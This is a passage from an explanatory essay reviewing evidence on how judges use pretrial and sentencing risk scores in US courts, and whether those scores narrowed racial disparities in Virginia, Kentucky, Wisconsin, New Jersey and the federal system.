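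The tick shortened some sentences without lowering total jail time. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that this happened because jail time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. The legislature had wanted the score to be a reason for leniency, but judges seem to have also treated a missing tick as a reason for severity.

Virginia's separate instrument for sex offences also had an unplanned effect. Sentences for rape fell on average after its introduction, even though it could only raise the top of the recommended range. In interviews, judges said that releasing someone who reoffends hurts them far more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The 2019 draft suggests that a low score gave them political cover to be lenient.

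Judges also lost little accuracy by ignoring the nonviolent score. Its area under the curve was 0.579, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's machine-learning model, which used many more inputs, reached only 0.591. The people assessed had all committed fairly minor offences, which makes their risks hard to tell apart. Judges used the score less over time, according to the 2019 draft.

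### Who gets leniency at the same score

Stevenson and Doleac then asked which defendants got longer or shorter sentences than others with the same score. The right-hand column below compares defendants who also had the same recommended sentence, the same judge and the same predicted risk in the researchers' own model. The percentages are converted from the appendix's estimates, which count a sentence without jail as two weeks.

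| Defendant | Sentence compared with others at the same score | With the further adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (could be chance) | 7% shorter |
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |

The leniency towards young people is the easiest to explain. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can therefore accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. If judges had followed every recommendation to divert, the assessment would have raised the incarceration rate of people under 30 by 9.4 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual 3.5 points.

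Something similar may explain the shorter sentences for unemployed people. The instrument included employment as a factor, and judges appear to have partly offset its effect, much as Starr would have wanted. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to another risk instrument, cites Virginia as a place where discretion limited both the harms and the benefits of the score.

No comparable principle justifies the longer sentences for Black defendants. A difference in average risk that the researchers' model could detect doesn't explain the gap either, because the model included race as a predictor. The judges may have known relevant facts that weren't on the worksheets, or they may have been biased. Prosecutors may share responsibility, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often agree on the sentence before the judge sees the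 case.

Virginia's courts sentenced Black defendants more harshly even before the score was introduced, so a racial gap among defendants with the same score doesn't prove that the score made the disparity worse. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether the racial gap grew more among eligible defendants than among others. In the appendix's six-year comparison, the incarceration gap barely changed. The gap in sentence length grew by about 6 percent, but the margin of error runs from a small decrease to an increase of about 15 percent.

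The 2019 draft found a growing racial gap in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were also more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants. This is a problem for the remedy claim, because if scores reduced bias, the courts that took them most seriously should have improved the most.

### Why 14 against 25.71 percent may not be an effect of jail

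A second study of Virginia, led by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, covers more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a Tulane University news release from January 2024, describes the instrument as AI, although it is a points worksheet. A recommendation for an alternative to incarceration raised the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent in drug cases, 11 percent in fraud cases and 6 percent in larceny cases. These results are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because people without a recommendation may have received more jail time.

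Ho found that the score by itself generally led judges to similar sentences for defendants of both races. The difference appeared in cases where the worksheet recommended an alternative to jail, which judges declined more often for Black defendants. Compared with similar white offenders, Black offenders missed out on probation by 6 percent, in the release's words, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

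According to the release, when the worksheet recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14 percent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, and 25.71 percent did if the judge chose incarceration. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending.

But judges chose which low-scoring people to jail, and they could see things the worksheet left out. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for an alternative. Half have a 10 percent chance of reoffending and half have a 30 percent chance, whatever sentence they get. The worksheet doesn't separate the two halves, but judges can partly tell them apart, perhaps from a defendant's behaviour in court or a treatment record.

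| | Lower-risk half | Higher-risk half | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the alternative | 400 | 100 | 14% |
| Judge chooses incarceration | 100 | 400 | 26% |

These invented numbers reproduce the gap almost exactly, even though jail has no effect on anyone in this example. If something like this happened in Virginia, the figures are evidence that judges spotted risk the score did not reflect, which is nearly the opposite of the release's conclusion.

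Differences between places could also contribute. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia, found that judges' use of the score depended partly on which alternative programmes were available locally. A county without drug treatment might jail more low-scoring people and also see more of them reoffend. If Black defendants were more often sentenced in such counties, this would also explain some of the racial gap in declined recommendations, unless Ho compared people within the same court.

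Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft offers a better test because it compares similar people on either side of the cutoff, where the tick changed their chance of jail. By that comparison, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Part of the reduction occurred because people in jail can't commit crimes outside it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that judges caused more crime by declining the recommendations.

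### Recommendations that carried no new prediction

Courts often introduce scores and recommended actions together, so it is hard to know which one affects judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its bail judges already had predictions of low, moderate or high risk before June 2011, when a new law began recommending against money bail for all defendants rated low or moderate risk.

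Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction behind it. Judges there already had the prediction, so adding the recommendation gave them no new information about risk. Decisions without money bail still became 50 percent more common for low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases.

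The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then, so the level itself could explain part of the increase in lenient decisions. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't, so any jump in judges' decisions must come from the level. By comparing the jump before and after the law, Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

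Another check covered people facing misdemeanor charges who had no missed hearings, open cases or convictions. A judge hardly needs a formula to see that these people are low risk, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone without a recommendation to do so takes all the criticism if that person commits a crime, while a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it. This fits how Virginia's judges described their own incentives. It also implies that officials can change bail decisions by choosing the score at which the recommendation changes, even if no one's predictions improve.

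The cover may not help all defendants equally. In an earlier paper on the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges might expect more blame if a Black defendant reoffends, or they might trust the prediction less. Ho found the same pattern in Virginia, where judges also overrode recommendations for leniency.

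### Judges who overrule the algorithm at bail hearings

Virginia's judges could lawfully pursue aims other than reducing risk, so the fact that reoffending didn't fall doesn't show that their overrides were mistakes. Bail decisions are a clearer test where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied one such place, an unnamed mid-Atlantic city that has given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s.

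The judges there receive a report with two scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation. It also gives the facts behind the scores, a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. The formula doesn't use race, but the report lists the defendant's race.

A judge may override the algorithm just because the judge prefers to release more or fewer people. To remove the effect of that preference, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's choices added two cases of misconduct for the same number of releases. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the economists, as in the New York research,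 used differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent outperformed the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

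The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants whose files looked much the same. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the formula lacked:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings that predicted more.
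- After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain people with low scores.
- The weaker judges set money bail more often. The better ones more often ordered treatment or counselling.

The economists also asked the judges what they considered when setting money bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. Of the evidence on overrides, this survey comes closest to showing that race influences judges' reasoning. But it covers only what judges admit to considering, so it isn't evidence of implicit bias.

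Angelova and colleagues tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence at the cost of more missed hearings. The results were similar across types of misconduct and across defendants' races, ages and charges. The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is therefore fairly secure for this city. The lessons about what makes a good judge are less secure, because the sample was only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and a tenth of them is about six people.

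### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated the PSA for people at their first hearing and gave it to the judge in a randomly chosen share of cases. The judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report the interim results for 1,891 cases:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
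|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 21% | 17% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9% | 7% |

Seven in ten decisions matched the recommendation when the judge hadn't seen it, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that judges "follow" a score. Showing the recommendation to the judge raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Some of those changes made decisions harsher and others more lenient, so the share of people given cash bail hardly changed.

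Because cases were randomly assigned, the researchers could also compare errors, even though nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Suppose each group has 100 cases, and 60 people in the first group but only 57 in the second get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. The two groups should contain about the same number of harmless people, so the judge must have required cash from about three more of them in the second group. The researchers could observe the opposite error directly, when someone given a signature bond then got into trouble.

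The judge's overall error rate did not change when the judge saw the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held across race and gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of earlier data from the trial, likewise found no substantial effect on racial differences. It did find tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

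This is the most reliable evidence that a score can leave racial disparity unchanged. But it comes from one county, and when a judge changes only a few decisions, researchers have little chance of detecting an increase or decrease in disparity.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have led to more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

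This result and the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm beat nine judges in ten, can both be right because they measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranks people. The Wisconsin trial tested the recommendations as the county had written them, which called for cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter. When most people would behave well if released, a harsher rule tends to make more mistakes even if it ranks them sensibly. The Wisconsin result is therefore clearer evidence against the county's thresholds than against the PSA's predictions.

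### Experiments and interviews

Laboratory experiments can hold everything constant except the score, but the participants are usually members of the public, and their answers don't affect whether anyone goes to jail. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

In a study by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Seeing the score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. People may therefore not give the same score the same weight for every defendant.

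Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested judges instead, using a hypothetical sentencing case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively well off. Risk information made the judges less likely to incarcerate the well-off defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. One possible reason is that judges without a score see poverty as a hardship that makes the offence less blameworthy, while a score leads them to see it as a sign of risk. If so, the score changed what the judges considered as well as their estimate of risk. But these judges, like those in Rachlinski and colleagues' study, knew the case was invented.

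Interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest another way scores can have lopsided effects. The judges invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. This eased several pressures, including heavy caseloads, public scrutiny and the legal duty to protect the public while imposing the mildest conditions that would work.

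If a judge cites high scores and forgets low ones, the score can only make decisions harsher. Groups with higher average scores would suffer most, even if the judge did this with every defendant. Interviews can't show how many decisions this changed, since a judge might have detained the same person anyway and cited the score only to explain the decision. Kentucky's experience also shows that judges will use a recommendation to justify leniency when the law provides one.

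### When discretion brings the bias back

It is tempting to measure the harm of discretion by counting overrides, but frequent overrides can reduce a racial gap as well as increase it. Suppose an instrument recommends release for 80 percent of white defendants and 70 percent of Black defendants. These invented figures show three ways a court might use it:

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
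|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows every recommendation | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Judge overrides at the same rates for both races | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Judge's overrides favour white defendants | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

In the second row, the judge detains 15 percent of defendants recommended for release and releases 35 percent of those recommended for detention, regardless of race. Because the decisions depend less on the score, the racial gap in detention is smaller than the gap in the score's recommendations. In the third row, the judge detains 10 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants recommended for release, and releases 40 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants recommended for detention. These overrides make the racial gap in detention five percentage points wider than it would be if the judge followed every recommendation.

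Both effects probably occur in real courts, which may be why Stevenson and Doleac found clear racial differences among defendants with the same score but no clear change in the statewide gap. A court therefore can't learn how discretion affects disparity from its overall override rate. It has to compare overrides by race, separately for lenient and harsh recommendations, and then compare the result with what judges did before they had a score.

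On that evidence, discretion lets racial disparity back in, at least in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges withheld recommended leniency from Black defendants more often. A race-blind formula can't correct a judge who treats its output differently by race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson and Doleac's warning that an algorithm designed to reduce bias in the scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use." But there is little sign that the scores gave judges a new bias. More often, the scores change too few decisions to remove much of the bias they already had.

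As with decisions made without scores, the records don't show a judge's motive, so it is uncertain how much of the disparity in overrides comes from implicit bias. Judges may also override some scores because of a real warning in the police report.

Discretion is most useful when the judge knows something relevant that the formula omits, as with the best bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, or when the law gives the judge a purpose beyond prediction, as with leniency towards young people in Virginia. Discretion can also protect defendants from a badly chosen threshold, as in Wisconsin.

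A court cannot tell good overrides from bad ones when the judge makes them. Angelova and colleagues could identify the better judges only afterwards, from the conduct of the people those judges released. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have improved the decisions of nine in ten judges and worsened those of the rest, and a court could not have used judges' experience and politics to identify the exceptions in advance.

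## What happened to racial disparities where scores were adopted

The last step of the remedy claim is that outcomes become fairer once judges have scores. Researchers can test this by comparing racial disparities before and after a court adopts an instrument. Disparities changed little in most places studied. They narrowed considerably in the federal courts, but it is hard to tell whether the scores caused this.

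### How one reform can narrow and widen a disparity

Suppose a court detains 40 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants. It then adopts a risk instrument, and the rates fall to 20 and 10 percent. With 1,000 defendants of each race, the disparity looks like this:

| Measure | Before | After | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in detention rates | 15 points | 10 points | Narrower |
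| Ratio of detention rates, Black to white | 1.6 | 2.0 | Wider |
| Ratio of release rates, Black to white | 0.80 | 0.89 | Narrower |
| Black share of people in jail | 62% | 67% | Wider |

A supporter can point out that the gap shrank by a third and that the court now jails 200 fewer Black defendants, compared with 150 fewer white ones. A critic can point out, also correctly, that Black defendants used to be 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to go to jail and are now twice as likely.

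The gap and the ratio diverge because the Black detention rate fell by more percentage points (20 against 15) but by a smaller proportion (50 percent against 60). This can easily happen when detention falls, because a higher rate can drop by more points. The gap better shows how many people a disparity affects, while the ratio better shows whether a reform helped both groups proportionally.

Both the gap and the ratio between Black and white defendants can be small in a court that treats both groups harshly. Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026) gives the share of people charged with violent felonies in 2024 whom judges jailed outright or required to post bail. In New York City, it was 49 percent for Black people and 38 percent for white people. Upstate, it was 81 and 74 percent. Both the gap and the ratio were smaller upstate,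 but judges there jailed or required bail from a much larger share of Black defendants than judges in the city did.

These measures also do not account for any difference in risk. The Kentucky, New Jersey and federal studies do not estimate unwarranted disparity, which is the racial gap among people with the same potential for misconduct. They can therefore show whether outcomes became more equal, but not whether judges became less biased.

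### Kentucky: an effect that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, who also co-wrote the main study of Virginia, examined more than a million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016, before and after a 2011 law recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges substantially changed the type of bail they set, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. Dropping money bail doesn't reduce detention when the defendant would have paid it anyway. The small increase in releases eroded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits.

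Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, summarise Stevenson's findings on race. Release without money bail and release within three days of booking became more common for both races, but increased more for white defendants. Differences between regions explained the resulting racial gap.

A new law can raise a state's release rate more for white defendants than for Black defendants even if no court treats the races differently. Suppose 90 percent of a state's Black defendants and half of its white defendants go to court in cities, and the rest in rural areas. City judges barely respond to the law, and their release rate rises by 2 percentage points for each race. Rural judges respond strongly, and their release rate rises by 12 points for each race. Across the state, the release rate rises by 3 points for Black defendants and 7 points for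 white defendants.

Stevenson therefore concluded that the law had no effect on racial disparity in detention once the analysis allowed for regional trends. By this analysis, the instrument did not, on average, add a racial double standard within courts. The result is less reassuring about the reform as a whole, because Black defendants in Kentucky got a smaller share of its benefit. Albright's finding that judges' overrides disadvantaged Black defendants is compatible with Stevenson's, because Albright compared people with the same risk level, while the regional explanation concerns which courts responded to the law.

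Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013, and a later study of 25,614 cases found that moderate and high scores raised the odds of money bail more for Black defendants than for white ones. But Lawson and colleagues rate that study as weak. It had no data from before the PSA, so it can't show whether the difference was new.

### New Jersey: a smaller jail population with much the same racial make-up

New Jersey's reform did far more to reduce the jail population. Its jails held about 6,000 fewer people in October 2018 than six years earlier, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*. Some of that fall came before the reform began in January 2017, but MDRC's *Study Finds New Jersey’s Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs* reports that pretrial detention afterwards was still lower than expected from earlier trends. Police also made fewer arrests and issued more summonses,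 which let people go home with a court date.

New Jersey Courts count the people in county jails on the first Wednesday of October. The Black share has moved like this:

| Year | Black share of the jail population |
|---|---|
| 2012 | about 54% |
| 2018 | about 54% |
| 2019 | about 54% |
| 2020 | nearly 60% |
| 2021 | 60.0% |
| 2022 | 58.8% |
| 2023 | 57.4% |
| 2024 | 55.9% |

The ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group, argues that the PSA "has not addressed the systemic racial bias" in who stays in jail, saying that Black people made up 54 percent of the jail population both before the reform and five years after it. The share was at its pre-reform level in 2018 and 2019, but by around 2022, when the group made the comparison, it had risen above that level, which would have strengthened the group's argument. The courts' report correctly stresses that the disparity has now fallen three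 years in a row, but the share in 2024 was still slightly above its 2012 level.

When a jail's population shrinks, Black people can benefit even if their share of it, and so the racial imbalance, stays the same. If a jail goes from 1,000 people to 600 and 54 percent are Black both times, the number of Black people in it falls from 540 to 324.

The jump in 2020 probably has little to do with scores. A single-day count mostly captures people with long stays, since someone jailed for 300 days is a hundred times as likely to be counted as someone jailed for three. Stays grew longer when the pandemic stopped jury trials. Courts had finished 78.2 percent of 2017's cases by the following October, but only 47.7 percent of 2020's. Delays matter most for people judges won't release, who tend to face serious charges. In 2022, 73.0 percent of Black people in the jails and 53.5 percent of white people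 faced a charge of the first or second degree, the two most serious. Slower trials could therefore raise the Black share of the jail population even if every judge used the PSA as before.

Most of the imbalance arises before a bail judge sees anyone. Black people were 15.2 percent of New Jersey's population in 2020. Between 2020 and 2023, they received 44 to 45 percent of criminal complaints and 52 to 54 percent of the warrants that send a person to jail to await a first hearing. These percentages are approximate because the courts' figures leave out expunged cases. Even a bail judge who treated everyone equally would start with a group of defendants in which Black people were greatly over-represented.

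MDRC studied the racial effects more formally in its *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study*, which used nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 to 2017 to compare outcomes for each race with what earlier trends predicted. *Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness* (Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. More people of both races got a summons instead of a warrant, and both groups got out of jail sooner. But the disparities that had been largest before the reform did not shrink meaningfully, and the largest of all were in arrests and initial jail bookings.

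Those data end after the reform's first year. A study that stopped so early in Kentucky would have missed judges drifting back to their earlier habits, and disparities in New Jersey could have grown or shrunk after that year. Anderson and colleagues also point out that racial equity was not an explicit goal of the reform. The Fund for New Jersey notes that the law did require that the instrument "not be discriminatory based on race", but an instrument could meet some version of that requirement without reducing any racial disparity in jail.

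### Why nobody can isolate the PSA's effect in New Jersey

New Jersey introduced the PSA on the same day as its new rules on bail and detention, so MDRC could estimate only their combined effect.

Ending cash bail was a large change by itself. On one day in 2012, 1,547 people, or 12 percent of those in New Jersey's county jails, were there because they had not paid bail of $2,500 or less. Since 2020 the share has never exceeded 1.2 percent. Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?* reports that in 2018 courts ordered only 102 of 44,383 eligible defendants to post bail, 90 of them after they had broken their release conditions. A state could have freed most of the people held on small bail amounts without using risk scores.

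The parts of the package could also have offset one another. Ending cash bail should help poorer defendants, who are disproportionately Black. The power to detain without bail could keep in jail some people who would previously have posted bail. The racial gap might appear unchanged if ending cash bail narrowed it and the PSA widened it, or if the reverse happened.

Changes to bail rules can shift racial disparities by themselves, as they did in Massachusetts. In 2017 the state required judges to consider what a defendant could afford. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that pretrial detention then fell by 40 percent for white people and 3.1 percent for Black people. The researchers, whose work the Harvard Kennedy School published, think a falling caseload may explain part of the decrease. If a state had adopted a risk instrument in the same year, people might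 well have blamed the instrument for this result.

To separate the PSA's effect from that of the other changes, New Jersey would have needed to introduce it at a different time, introduce it in some counties before others, or show judges the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did.

### The federal courts: a large fall in the ratio

The most encouraging trend is in the federal courts, where officers recommend detention or release and judges usually agree. Lowenkamp and colleagues analysed 653,643 recommendations for Black and white defendants between October 2004 and March 2024. For each month, they divided the rate at which officers recommended detention for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. A straight line fitted to these ratios falls from 1.68 to 1.17, which means that officers went from being 68 percent more likely to recommend detention for Black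 defendants than for white defendants to being 17 percent more likely.

The researchers then tested whether the trend changed when officers began using the PTRA, the federal risk instrument, which became available in 2009. They chose two dates to test: October 2011, when officers first completed the PTRA before the hearing in more than half of cases, and July 2014, when completing it became part of officers' official workload.

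Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a separate line to each period. At each date the line may jump, which would mean an immediate effect, and it may also change slope, which would mean a gradual one. With rounded numbers, the fitted ratio is:

**R = 1.563 + 0.001t − 0.079A − 0.005a − 0.027B + 0.002b**

Here t is the number of months since the start. A is 0 before October 2011 and 1 from then on, and a is the number of months since that date. B and b are defined the same way for July 2014. The monthly slope is 0.001 before October 2011, 0.001 − 0.005 = −0.004 from then until July 2014, and −0.004 + 0.002 = −0.002 afterward.

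| Date | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | 1.56 |
| September 2011 | 1.64 |
| October 2011 | 1.56 |
| July 2014 | about 1.40 |
| March 2024 | 1.18 |

The ratio rose slightly until 2011, dropped when use of the PTRA passed 50 percent, and then kept falling. Neither the jump nor the change of slope in 2014 was statistically significant, and the ratio continued to fall after that year.

Lowenkamp and colleagues suggest that the PTRA may have structured officers' decisions, and so reduced their reliance on criminal history and the influence of implicit bias. They say their study can't show this. Every district got the PTRA, so there is no comparison group, and they could not find districts that used it heavily and districts that used it lightly that were similar enough to compare.

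The lack of a comparison group matters a great deal here because most of the fall was gradual. The immediate drop of 0.079 is about a sixth of the total decline since September 2011, and its margin of error runs from almost nothing to 0.157. Crediting the PTRA with the rest means assuming that the ratio would otherwise have kept rising slowly for another twelve years, to about 1.8. Many other things could have changed the trend in that time.

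Racial disparity in state imprisonment, where the PTRA plays no part, also fell by 40 percent between 2000 and 2020. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, lists possible reasons that include changes in policing, a shift in drug use from cocaine to opioids, and drug dealers' move from street corners to smartphones. The same changes could have altered which defendants reached federal court. However, they do not fully explain why the federal ratio began to fall only around 2011, since the state disparity was already falling in the years when the federal ratio was flat or rising.

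The choice of date is another weakness. It is based on when officers had filled in the form in half of all cases, a rule of thumb for when an organisation has put a new practice into effect. Filling in the form doesn't show that they relied on it. The model also doesn't allow for a change in trend in 2009, when the first officers started using the PTRA.

The ratio of Black to white detention recommendations can also fall because detention becomes more common overall. Federal detention rose over the period to more than two-thirds of defendants. If officers recommend detention for 75 percent of white defendants, the ratio can't exceed 1.33 even if they recommend it for every Black defendant. Suppose the rates rise from 34 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for white defendants to 88 and 75 percent. The ratio falls from 1.70 to 1.17, but the gap only shrinks from 14 points to 13, and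 officers recommend detention for far more people of both races.

These rates are invented, and the article doesn't report the real ones by race. The researchers repeated the analysis with adjustments for the detention rate and the mix of charges, and the results hardly changed. That makes compression a less likely explanation for the sudden drop in 2011. But the adjustment assumes that each additional percentage point in the detention rate changes the ratio by the same amount, which isn't true when rates have a ceiling. Publishing the gap in percentage points alongside the ratio would largely settle the question.

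Lowenkamp helped build the PTRA, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, particularly since the same group produced the favourable federal simulation.

### What 21 studies found

Lawson and colleagues searched for every study of how a risk instrument affected racial disparities in real legal decisions, and found 21, all American. Sixteen concerned decisions before a verdict, and five concerned juveniles. In ten, the instrument neither created nor worsened disparities. The reviewers classed the results of another eight as beneficial. The remaining three found that an instrument had made one racial group's treatment harsher relative to another's, and in one of these, white people on probation in Kansas fared worse. The reviewers conclude that there is enough evidence to support using the instruments, especially before trial.

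As an answer to critics who expected scores to make disparities much worse, this is fairly strong. It is much weaker as support for the remedy claim. Ten of the studies found no effect, and a remedy has to do more than avoid harm. The eight beneficial results also look less impressive one by one:

| Place and type of study | What happened to the racial difference |
|---|---|
| Texas, adults before trial | Narrowed |
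| Oregon, juvenile detention | Narrowed |
| Minnesota, simulation of prison programmes | Would narrow |
| Kentucky, adults before trial | White defendants gained more |
| Several sites, simulation of the PSA | White defendants would gain more |
| Pennsylvania, juvenile detention | Similar decreases for both races |
| Ohio, adults before trial | No white comparison group |
| Louisiana, juvenile detention | No white comparison group |

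Only the first three show or predict a smaller racial difference. The review counts Albright's Kentucky study as beneficial because more Black defendants avoided money bail, even though the gap between the races grew. An earlier review, from 2019, showed the same pattern. Five of its six studies found that fewer people from minority groups went to jail or other restrictive placements after a court adopted an instrument, but only two found that disparities shrank.

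The reviewers graded six of the 21 studies as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. The studies commonly lacked data from before the instrument was adopted, controlled for few differences between the groups, or covered agencies that scored only some of the people they should have scored. The grades are an imperfect guide, because the Wisconsin trial was rated weak even though it was the only study to assign scores at random, which is the best way to separate the effect of a score from other influences.

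Lawson and colleagues consider a before-and-after comparison the ideal design. Only two studies with this design earned a strong grade, and their findings conflict. In Indiana, a study of 7,204 cases found that more defendants of both races were released without money bail after courts adopted an instrument. Racial disparities existed before and after adoption, with no sign that the instrument changed them, even though it predicted differently by race. This suggests that a flaw in a score does not necessarily affect outcomes if judges give the score limited weight.

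The Texas study, a doctoral dissertation covering 143,092 cases from 2011 to 2014, is the best evidence that a score can reduce disparities in practice. Before judges had the score, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 10 percent less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, and 40 percent more likely to stay in jail before trial. Both differences narrowed afterwards, while disparities elsewhere did not change. This is a single study, though, and its result may depend on how Texas judges set bail before they had a score.

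The reviewers could not pool the results into one average because the studies measured too many different outcomes. Counting studies instead gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, and a study that detects no change may have been too small to detect one. The reviewers found little research on Hispanic or Indigenous people, none from outside the United States, and none on instruments that guide a professional's judgment without calculating a score. Almost half of the studies had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

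### Evidence since the review

The reviewers stopped collecting studies in July 2023, so they missed the federal time series, MDRC's racial results from New Jersey, and a broader 2024 MDRC study, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes*. In the two jurisdictions where that study could account for charge severity and risk level, racial disparities persisted. Differences in risk scores therefore don't fully explain the different outcomes for Black and white defendants in places that use the scores.

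The most recent evidence comes from New York City, whose courts use a release assessment that designers rebuilt to reduce both detention and disparities. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*, by ideas42, the behavioural-science group that worked on the assessment, reports that the use of bail changed by no more than 3.5 percentage points for any of three racial and ethnic groups, and acknowledges that disparities remain. In October 2025, Shang reported on research by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that the city's judges do not follow the assessment's recommendations and depart from them inconsistently across races. The 11-point racial gap in violent felony cases in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what the assessment would do if judges followed it.

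## Correcting the scores, limiting their use or abandoning them

A developer can remove the racial gap from a score, but only by using race, and American law makes that difficult. Some reformers would keep the formula and restrict how courts use the score. Many civil rights groups want courts to stop using pretrial risk scores altogether.

### Subtracting the gap from each input

In New York, inputs such as prior convictions differed by race even among people with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the difference from each input before the formula uses it:

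**X̃ₖ = Xₖ − Γₖ × G**

Here Xₖ is the defendant's value for input k, such as 1 for a prior conviction and 0 for none. Γₖ is the racial gap in that input among people with equal misconduct potential, and G is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one.

The invented four-input instrument scored Black defendants four points higher than white defendants who would behave the same way. Prior convictions were 15 percentage points more common among the Black defendants, so Γ for that input is 0.15. After the correction, a Black defendant with a conviction has a value of 0.85 instead of 1, and one without a conviction has −0.15 instead of 0. A conviction is worth 20 points, so either defendant's score falls by 3 points. Correcting the other three inputs brings the total reduction to 4 points, which equals the unwarranted gap.

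If the weights stay fixed, the correction is a flat discount for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues also recalculate the weights using the adjusted inputs. In New York City, the new model gave more weight to prior misdemeanor convictions and less to missed hearings and drink-driving charges. It eliminated the 2.5-point gap in scores. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted risk and actual outcomes, was 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's.

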